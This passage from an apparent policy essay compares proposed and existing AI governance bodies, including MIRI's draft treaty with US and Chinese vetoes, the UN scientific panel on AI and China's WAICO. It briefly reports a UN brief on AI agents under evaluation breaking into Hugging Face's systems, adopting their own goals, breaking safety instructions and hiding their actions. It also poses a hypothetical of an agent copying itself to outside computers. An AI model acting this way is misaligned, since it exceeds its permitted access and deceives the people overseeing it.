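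One reader called the proposal a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes and asked why China, Europe or anyone else would agree to it. The criticism is right about routine decisions, which the United States could make against everyone else's wishes, but wrong about major ones, because the 67% belongs to all nine founders, not just the Five Eyes. The proposal describes the arrangement as temporary, though the draft has no rule that would force it to end. In reply to the worry about concentrated power, another reader pointed out that private development already carries a huge risk of it, since one company could pull far ahead of the rest.

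China's place is the harder problem. MacAskill leaves it out of the founders because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it, but he would encourage it to buy equity. It could buy at most the 23 points for sale, which would not be enough to block a major decision alone. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over satellites and in 1971 set up a rival organization, Intersputnik, with its allies. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but a second AGI project would end the monopoly that is supposed to give the first one time to slow down. MacAskill would cut off AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier models, but China might prefer losing that trade to joining a project in which it expected to lose every important vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead gives the United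 States and China a veto each.

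## A draft treaty that gives the United States and China a veto each

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, believes that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. Forethought's project would let the United States make most decisions alone, but MIRI's draft would require the United States and China to agree on them. This would give a veto over almost everything to the two countries best able to break the treaty. Baruch, by contrast, wanted in 1946 to stop countries from vetoing their own punishment.

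The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect.

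### A Council of two

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's first members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the technical body's Director-General and approves "challenge inspections" (short-notice visits to suspected sites). All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions alone. The two governments pay for the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they agree between themselves.

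The technical body is the secretariat. It tracks chips, coordinates the monitoring of data centers, decides which research to restrict and proposes changes to the treaty's technical limits. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall the Director-General.

With two members and a consensus rule, a decision passes only when both vote yes, which is one of four combinations of votes. On Coleman's measures, each government's power to prevent action is 100% and its power to initiate action is 33%. The draft lets the Council admit other countries with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but each would also get a veto under the same rule. With five members, each member's power to initiate action would fall to about 3%. The two founders would therefore have good reason to keep the Council small, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes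 it as consisting of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

Article IV gives the same two countries another veto. A laboratory in any member country needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site, before it can use more than 10²² operations. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision and no grounds for refusal. Sixteen H100s could reach that threshold in about a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A Brazilian university could therefore need approval from both countries for a fairly modest experiment.

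### An emergency limit that lasts thirty days

Suppose the technical body learns that a new training method makes models dangerous with a tenth of the permitted training operations. The Director-General normally proposes a change and waits. But where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that members must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. In this case, the Director-General lowers the training limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, and the new limit binds every member at once. It lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

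The limit might not last even those thirty days. Emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but the clause that lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions makes no exception for emergencies. If the veto applies immediately, either government could cancel the new limit on the first day. The draft doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same limit again on day 31, though either government could presumably veto that too.

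If China approves the new ceiling and the United States does nothing, the ceiling returns to 10²⁴ operations. The American government does not have to object in public or give a reason, which would suit it if American AI companies wanted the limit gone. Laboratories could also take advantage quickly, because 1,000 H100s could complete a run that size in about 12 days if MIRI's assumptions about chip speed are right.

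In this example, though, the inspectors give China a second way to maintain the limit. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations still needs Chinese approval, so Beijing could tell its inspectors to refuse any above 10²³. A lapse would do more harm where the inspectors' approval isn't required. If the Director-General had cut the maximum size of unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to 8, a lapse would let clusters between those sizes go unmonitored again. If the emergency rule had banned a line of research, scientists could legally resume it and publish the results, and a later vote couldn't undo the spread of that knowledge.

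The Director-General can also allow exceptions, such as for medical AI or safety tests, and some of these can exceed the ceiling on training. An exception stands unless a Council member vetoes it, while an emergency restriction ends unless both members approve it. Exceptions are therefore easier to keep than emergency restrictions, which is odd in a treaty meant to prevent extinction.

MIRI could reverse this by keeping emergency limits in force until both governments agreed to lift them. But then a Director-General with one ally on the Council could ban a whole field of research indefinitely. A smaller change would keep each government's veto but continue a limit unless a Council member openly voted against it and gave its reasons.

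### No director, no budget or no recall

If the United States and China cannot agree on a Director-General, the post stays empty. The draft sets no deadline for filling it, does not provide for an acting head, and does not let the previous Director-General stay on. The original limits would still bind members, and the two governments could continue inspections. But only the Director-General can use the emergency power, so either government could prevent tighter limits by rejecting every candidate. The United States stopped the WTO's appeal court in much the same way.

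Fixed limits would also weaken over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. After two years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The treaty's restrictions on research should slow this trend, but MIRI doubts they would stop it entirely, so the treaty includes a power to adjust the limits.

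A Director-General who wanted a second term would also need the consent of both governments. Either could withhold consent to punish the Director-General for an unwelcome emergency limit, so it might be safest for the Director-General not to use the power to impose one.

A deadlock over money would probably hurt the two governments more. The draft has no rule for a year without a budget and no penalty for not paying. If they split the costs equally, either could withhold half the money, and no other member would have to replace it. But the treaty requires unmonitored chip factories to stop making AI chips and forbids moving AI chips without the technical body's approval. A government that closed the technical body would therefore stop its own country's legal trade in AI chips as well as its rival's. The WHO's largest donor faced no comparable harm when it stopped paying.

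Existing data centers might escape this effect. They must power off their chips if the technical body finds that it cannot verify how the chips are being used, but a body without staff could not make that finding. Each government would still pay its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

The rule on removing a Director-General is the least clear. Article III states only that the Council "can recall" one. A recall needs consensus only if it counts as a "proactive" decision, a word the draft does not define. MIRI's description of the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus" suggests that a recall would need it, but recall is not among the functions listed there.

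If the draft means that recall needs consensus, either government can protect a Director-General who favors it until the term ends. The other could veto the Director-General's decisions but could not use its veto to make them investigate a laboratory or issue an emergency limit. If the draft lets one government order a recall alone, no Director-General could safely find fault with either. The draft also names no grounds for dismissal and provides no hearing, although the tribunal that heard José Bustani's case held that a director was entitled to one. The independent panel and short deadline would help here, as they would have at the OPCW, provided the two governments did not have to agree on each panelist when a dispute arose.

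### Why MIRI chose these two countries

MIRI thinks the rules should match the distribution of power. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. No halt can work without both countries, and MIRI doubts that either would accept a halt it did not control. A small Council also makes the agreement quicker to change.

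The other reason is that neither country would trust an international inspectorate to tell it whether its rival was cheating. Each would therefore run its own verification, using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This protects well against capture of its staff. If Chinese officials persuaded an inspector to soften a report, the Americans would still have the underlying data and their own sources to check it against.

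Consensus also protects the original limits from being relaxed. If a newly elected American president wanted to raise the ceiling on training, China could refuse, and the United States could refuse a similar proposal from China. Abecassis, a member of the MIRI team, compares the arrangement to former enemies forming a defensive coalition against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if both governments see the threat the same way, and MIRI accepts that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

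MIRI also admits that its plan would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could also use the tracking of researchers and chips for repression. MIRI answers that without a treaty, a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Two governments checking each other would be less dangerous than that, but avoiding that outcome does not require excluding every other government from the Council.

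### What the other members can do

The draft gives the other members very little power. The Council can invite countries of its choice to take part in debates. Any member can recommend an amendment, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt", and attend a review conference every three years. Each member also sends a representative to the division of the technical body that decides which research to restrict. This is their best chance to influence policy, but the draft does not explain how the division makes decisions, and either the United States or China could veto them.

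Other members would also have to obey rules they had not accepted. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, without ratification by anyone else. The United States and China could therefore add to every other member's obligations while exempting themselves. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, cyberattacks or air strikes if other members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

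Countries in the chip industry would give up the most. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under the draft, it could not sell a chipmaking machine to Japan unless both Council members agreed. The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. MIRI expects Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, to follow the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which claims Taiwan, could then veto changes to the rules governing the island's main industry.

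The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have their strongest leverage before they joined. MIRI argues that a coalition can stop superintelligence without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. On that argument, the coalition could succeed without a country that has no chip industry, but it would need these four. They could ask for seats on the Council or, to avoid adding four more vetoes, for a rule that amendments need the consent of most members.

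Members outside the Council would also have to show the United States and China where their chips are. Both powers would receive the technical body's full registers, which list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every large cluster. The two strongest military powers would then have a target list covering every member, of the kind the Soviet government feared in 1946. The other members would have no right to the same information about the United States and China.

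### If the two powers stall or collude

The consensus rule would cause the most trouble when one of the two powers came under suspicion. If American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese training run, China could block a challenge inspection, because the inspection needs consensus on the Council. If China agreed, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it could still reject individual inspectors. A finding that China had broken the treaty would presumably need its consent as well.

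Besides these inspections, MIRI's draft would have staff and sensors monitor declared data centers continuously and would let whistleblowers claim asylum. A refusal to admit inspectors would itself be suspicious. But after a refusal, the United States would have to choose between waiting, imposing its own penalties and attacking the site. Article XII allows a member to use force as a last resort. The Council would review afterwards whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but the United States could veto a finding against itself. Under these rules, either power could easily block the peaceful steps, but neither could stop the other from using force.

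Some critics doubt that such an agreement would last that long. One had run wargames of similar regimes and reported that the regimes often broke down. Another asked why a superpower would give up power it could never take back, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had refused an international authority in 1946. MIRI's team replied that countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips or risk having others disrupt their work. This gives most countries a strong incentive to join, but the incentive is much weaker for the United States and China because the threat depends on their cooperation.

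The draft does not specify what happens to the Council if the United States or China leaves. During the one-year notice period, the departing government apparently keeps its veto, including over arrangements for removing its own chips. Afterwards, the other would be the only member left, so its decision alone would count as consensus. MIRI mentions that each power could hold switches that permanently shut down the other's chips, which would make leaving harder. The draft does not include these switches, and a government might hesitate to accept them because its rival could switch off hospitals' AI systems during an unrelated crisis.

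Collusion between the two governments is less likely than stalemate, because each would worry that the other gained more from a secret bargain, but it would be harder for anyone else to stop. The two could agree to raise the training ceiling or quietly excuse each other's military laboratories, and no other member could block them. The Director-General could, however, publish detailed test results if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. A veto could not undo publication, so this power is a real check, although the Director-General might lose the job for using it.

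### MIRI's earlier draft and other plans to share control

MIRI had first designed a body with a much wider membership. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto. The numbers in the table are for votes in which all fifteen members take part.

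| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All members, on a scale based on the UN's | The United States and China |
| Who appoints and removes the head | Ten of the 15 Council members | The United States and China together; the recall rule is unclear |
| Who can block a decision | Eight Council members, or six on appointing or recalling the head | The United States or China alone |
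| Who can force a decision through | Eight Council members, or ten on appointing or recalling the head | Only the United States and China together |

Eight votes would be enough to order an inspection of an American or Chinese site. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power, but when the thirty days end, the Council has 24 hours to seek consensus and then decides by majority. Eight other members could therefore keep a tighter limit in force even if the United States and China both opposed it. The five permanent members together would be one vote short of blocking a Director-General.

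The earlier draft also protects information better. The agency may not share details of a declared training run unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give every member enough information to judge the finding. Its inspectors do not represent the United States or China. If the agency does not respond to a proposed run within thirty days, the run may go ahead unless the agency asks for more time. This deadline would prevent two rivals from delaying a harmless project indefinitely, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous project through.

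In principle, this design is better for nearly every country except the United States and China, whose participation matters most. Governments with little AI of their own could impose limits on those two countries, which could respond by leaving or by pressing the ten elected members one at a time, as the United States pressed governments at the OPCW. MIRI itself warned that countries might not trust such an agency to stay independent of its most powerful members. It suggested a bilateral agreement as an alternative, and the November draft adopts much of that idea. That draft still describes its Council as modeled on the IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto, so the description is probably left over from the earlier version.

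Two votes from the earlier draft might be worth restoring. One would let a majority of a wider council order inspections, so a suspected power would have to defy other governments openly instead of using a veto. The other would let a majority extend an emergency limit for, say, six months, so neither power could end it by doing nothing. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over permanent changes, the decisions they have the most reason to guard.

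*A Narrow Path*, another plan to prevent extinction from AI, would begin with measures in individual countries. According to the plan, these should prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. International institutions would then be added to keep the controls stable. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* objects that national regulators may serve political or industrial interests. It cites China's securities regulator, which blocked Ant Group's share offering in 2020 after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation. MIRI's draft has the same weakness because it relies on each country's own agency to punish banned research, though American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

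One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that its joint AI project, GUARD, should sell shares and subscriptions to make the industry more willing to accept it. The project would then have income that governments did not control, and investors who wanted it to release products.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would also replace the AI race with a joint international project. MIRI rejects such a project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. However, the conditions MIRI suggests for ending the halt include a globally monitored project to develop AI. The United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions had been met, and they could then write that project's rules without the other members' consent.

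Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2026, also starts with a deal between the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as joint regulation that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. If other countries had advanced AI, they could bargain with the two powers even without votes. But more countries could then break the agreement, and inspectors would have more laboratories to watch.

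## Two AI bodies already set up: the UN scientific panel and the Shanghai organization

Governments have not adopted any of these plans, and the bodies they have created since 2025 are much weaker. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, writes reports. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is supposed to spread AI skills and technology, mainly in developing countries. Neither can inspect a laboratory or license a model, and the founders of both excluded military AI from their remits.

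### Who chooses the UN panel

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates for the UN scientific panel and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration" but need not accept them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The resolution has no rule on reappointing or dismissing them.

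This gives the Secretary-General most of the influence over appointments. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Assembly voted on the chosen 40 as a single list, so a government that disliked one name had to accept it or oppose all 40. The great powers still have some indirect influence, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto candidates for Secretary-General, and António Guterres will no longer be in office when the next list is due in 2029.

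The nationality limit means Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats, though many of the world's leading AI researchers are American. The affiliation limit is weaker because it applies to each employer separately. In June 2026, Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology companies. The limits allow this if no more than two of the four work for the same company and no more than two are American. The resolution does not bar employees of companies or governments, and the UN's *Panel Members* lists the private sector and government among the members' backgrounds.

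Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. It also does not specify who should examine them or when a member should stay out of a discussion.

The Secretary-General has to support the panel "within existing resources", so it has no budget of its own. States, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. By July 2026 the panel had named four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or its members' declarations of interest.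 Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel could manage if one of the four stopped paying. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the contributions.

### The vote of 117 to 2

The Assembly created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The list passed 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

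According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a related annual meeting of governments and other groups, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The representative objected to the UN trying "to regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, and the resolution requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive". The objection makes more sense as a worry that an official UN assessment of AI risks could later become the basis for rules that the United States does not want.

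Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. Under the resolution's rules, Ukraine could not object to one candidate without withholding its support from the other 39. A separate vote on any candidate challenged by, say, twenty governments would have let the Assembly consider the complaint, but it would also have given governments a way to remove scientists whose views they disliked.

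Britain voted for the list but urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left both questions to the panel.

### The panel's first reports

At its first meeting on 3 March 2026, the panel elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy and human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late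 to act. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

The panel's most pointed work so far is a short brief on an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The brief concludes that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

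The American government had opposed the panel, and seven months later the panel criticized OpenAI, a leading American company, in front of the world's governments. No government had to approve the brief, and UN officials had no right to review it. This is good evidence that neither the American government nor OpenAI controls the panel. It is weaker evidence that the panel is independent of other governments, since the panel has not yet published a similar brief on a company from China or from one of its donor countries.

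Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The brief makes it unlikely that those ties protected OpenAI from criticism. But donors can also affect which subjects experts think are important, which is harder to detect. Published declarations would let outsiders judge whether that had happened.

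Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and so little to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. In February, China had asked the panel to treat building countries' capacity to use AI as a "core issue". If the experts followed their own interests against the wishes of most governments, political scientists would call it slippage. But the experts may have judged the risks correctly, and a panel that wrote only what governments asked for would be of little use. The report did not explain how the panel chose its priorities or settled disagreements, and said only that "no member endorses every point".

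The secretariat is another example of the gap Lall found between formal and actual autonomy. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, because UN agencies compete with one another for responsibilities and money. The resolution therefore calls for support from across the UN system, but in practice that office coordinates the secretariat, with some staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. But the 40 members have other jobs and meet mostly online, so the staff who prepare the meetings and handle the drafts could gain a lot of influence without anyone planning it.

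### The advisory council that governments left out

The UN's climate panel has a plenary, a meeting of all its member governments, that sets its procedures and approves the summary of each report line by line. The AI panel has no plenary. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, for guidance on administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, and the Assembly adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules.

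*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford University, had suggested a middle way. It paired a committee of 15 to 20 experts with an advisory council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The experts could not have direct ties to industry or government. They would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote. The council would also approve the choice of experts and the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

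The proposal is meant to balance scientific credibility against political influence. Governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in, and Morse and colleagues expected government support to give the report more publicity and more effect on policy. But if the council needed consensus, as the climate panel does, one government could hold up a sentence, and AI changes too fast for such delays. The footnote would let a government object publicly without stopping anyone else from publishing.

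| | The panel as created | The Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors | Left open, with the council advising on the budget |
| Who appoints the experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 27 of the 40 council states, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can block a report | No government; the panel had not explained its own rule by July 2026 | 14 council states |
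| Who can change its text | Only the panel | 27 council states |

Suppose the experts write that most leading companies could not stop one of their own AI agents from copying itself to outside computers. The United States and China might both want to delete the sentence, but they would need 25 other states to agree. If they failed, each could add a footnote, so readers would see both the finding and who disputed it.

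The council's vote on the whole report is a weaker part of the design. Fourteen states could refuse to approve it and demand changes that could never win 27 votes. Morse and colleagues reduce this danger by having working groups of experts publish their reports first, as preliminary drafts. Governments could then delay the official version, but the evidence would already be public, and anyone could see what the council had changed. A brief like the one on OpenAI could also come out as a preliminary draft without a council vote.

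A large enough group could still rewrite the science. Oweke's bloc of 134 countries makes up 69% of the UN's members, so if the council reflected the whole membership, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, and it would need only 27 to amend anything. Those countries disagree about a lot and would rarely vote as one, but the possibility that they could may help explain why richer governments wanted no council at all.

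The Assembly's choice protects the text better from governments but gives them less reason to use it. Governments still have one strong means of control, because the Assembly can decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel should continue on its present terms. The first comprehensive report is due in the same year as that review, so members who want the panel to survive will know that they are writing for the governments that decide its future. Renewing the panel automatically unless a majority voted against it would put less pressure on them.

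### What the Shanghai agreement provides

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan and Serbia. Six more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. The United States, India and the European Union countries are not among the 37 listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published in August for European standards bodies.

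Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzed the agreement in August 2026. The agreement creates a Council of all the members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two thirds of the members must attend for the Council to meet. The Council decides by consensus, but if members cannot agree after making every effort, two thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. The table shows what that requires if nobody abstains.

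| Members | Needed to hold a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is just short of two thirds. In a full meeting of 38, China would need 25 partners to pass a decision and 12 to block one. Those rules are more equal than the IMF's, and much more equal than Forethought's plan for an AGI project. How much they matter will depend on whether members vote. If WAICO's Council almost always looks for consensus, as the FAO's governing bodies do, any member could hold up a decision, but few would want to be the one to obstruct the host.

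The first row of the table matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify, Xinhua reported. Two more ratifications would therefore be enough to start the organization. If only two of the three members attended a meeting and one abstained, the other could decide alone.

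Even without such an extreme case, a few early members could write most of the rules that are still missing. The Council has yet to adopt its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and the scale of members' dues. In a Council of three, China would need one partner to pass any of these. The other 35 founders would then join under rules already in force, and if changing them took a two-thirds vote, China and 12 partners could block any change. The founders could avoid this by treating all early rules as temporary until, say, 20 countries had joined and voted on them again. For now, a government can best influence the rules by ratifying quickly.

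WAICO can draw on more sources of income than most of the bodies discussed so far. Members will pay yearly dues on a scale based on the contribution classes of the UN's Universal Postal Union, and the Council can also consider their level of development and ability to pay. The organization may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and it can earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organization's purposes.

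That condition probably would not prevent the kind of influence that earmarked money gives donors at the WHO. One of WAICO's functions is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. If a Chinese company gave its models and computing time to ten African health ministries through WAICO, the gift would advance the organization's purposes and also give the company ten new customers. Magliveras mentions no cap on what one member or donor may pay, and no duty, like the UN panel's, to publish contributions.

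Any country can apply to join, with the Council's approval. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) contrast this with Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which they say expect members to share certain political values. Their paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, was written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing before the signing. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

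### China as initiator and host

A host government can influence an organization without using its vote. It controls visas, buildings and communications, and its courts may have power over the staff unless a treaty gives the staff immunity. Suppose a Kenyan official at WAICO tests several AI models for use in hospitals and finds a popular Chinese one unsafe. If keeping the job requires a visa that China can refuse to renew, the official has a reason to soften the report. The test results would probably also be stored on computers in Shanghai.

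Host countries usually sign a headquarters agreement in which they promise to admit staff and delegates and to protect the organization's offices and files from the local authorities. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes one for WAICO. The founders may still be negotiating it, since SESEC reported in August that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance.

Hosting alone does not give a country control. Switzerland hosts the WHO, WIPO and the WTO but runs none of them. The United States hosts the UN and still lost the vote on the scientific panel by 115 votes. China's position at WAICO is stronger because it also proposed the organization and has by far the most advanced AI industry among the members. In most international bodies, different countries hold those roles and can restrain one another.

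The rules that would restrain China are mostly about the Council. China has no veto, and the Council elects a chair every year "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which should make it hard for one country to keep the post. A third of the members can also block a Chinese donation by objecting to it. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are used to disagreeing with larger powers and could lead a group of 13.

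The Secretariat, which will do the daily work, is much less protected. Magliveras describes how the Council's chair is elected but gives no rule for choosing or dismissing the head of the Secretariat. He also mentions no ban on governments instructing the staff, like the one in the IAEA's Statute. If China supplied the first head and lent most of the staff, as a host might offer to do for a new organization short of money, other members could outvote China in the Council but would still depend on Chinese officials to carry out their decisions. Comsat had a similar advantage as the manager of Intelsat, and the other members took years to end that advantage.

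Before the Secretariat begins work, the Council could reduce this advantage by barring the host's nationals from heading the Secretariat for the first two terms, limiting how many staff any one government may lend, and publishing the headquarters agreement. China would probably find the first rule hardest to accept. That rule would also be the easiest for outsiders to check.

### Two accounts of what WAICO is for

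In an account CCTV News published in July, Chinese officials said WAICO's members would cooperate under the principle of sovereign equality and remain free to work with anyone else. They said joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's own AI development. The organization would give priority to training people and sharing technology with developing countries, then to joint projects between members, and it would support the UN's work on AI.

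The critics in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, worry more about WAICO's influence than about what it might order its members to do. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that an organization can shape what governments see as normal practice by training their officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He thinks China will use WAICO to make its own approach to AI, including state control of information, look like one accepted model among several. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects Chinese standards to spread through infrastructure and AI models more than through documents. She also thinks WAICO's members could become a standing group that supports China's positions at the UN.

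These accounts can both be true. If a ministry trained its staff on Chinese models and built its records around them, switching would be slow and expensive, even if no rule prevented it. Its government would remain sovereign and could leave WAICO with a year's notice, as the Chinese officials say, but it might hesitate to vote against the country that supplied the system.

Open models weaken this kind of dependence. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the collection, notes that Chinese companies have released many models that anyone can download, run and change. China could not switch off a model that Kenya already ran on its own computers. It would have more influence over a country that used Chinese data centers or needed regular updates and engineers from China. Whether the critics' fears are justified therefore depends partly on whether WAICO's projects teach members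 to run AI themselves or sell it to them as a service.

Whether WAICO's members would vote as a bloc is harder to judge. If all 38 had voted together on the UN panel, they would have made up 31% of the countries that took part, close to the third needed to block a two-thirds decision. But Brazil, Vietnam, Serbia and Iran have very different foreign policies, and many countries would join for training and cheap technology without promising their votes in return. Blablová herself thinks WAICO may mostly repackage projects that China already had with individual countries. She also thinks it could encourage better testing, which would be useful because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to misuse than comparable Western ones. If the Secretariat published an unfavorable test of a Chinese model, that would be good evidence that it was independent of its host.

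### Little power over states

A state would gain little by capturing the UN panel, which only writes reports. The United States apparently decided that it was enough to oppose the panel without trying to control it. That could change if governments gave the panel's findings legal effect. For example, a treaty might lower its limit on training whenever the panel judged that a certain danger had become likely. Each of the 40 seats would then matter much more, and the great powers would have a reason to fight over the Secretary-General's list and the conflict-of-interest rules, which were not designed for that kind of pressure.

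Capture is more likely at WAICO because China holds so many advantages there, but members can refuse its advice or leave. The harm would therefore build up slowly, as governments came to depend on Chinese suppliers, and might be hard to trace to any one decision. Voting rules offer little protection against this. Members would be safer if WAICO's projects used equipment and models from several countries, so that they could change suppliers without starting again.

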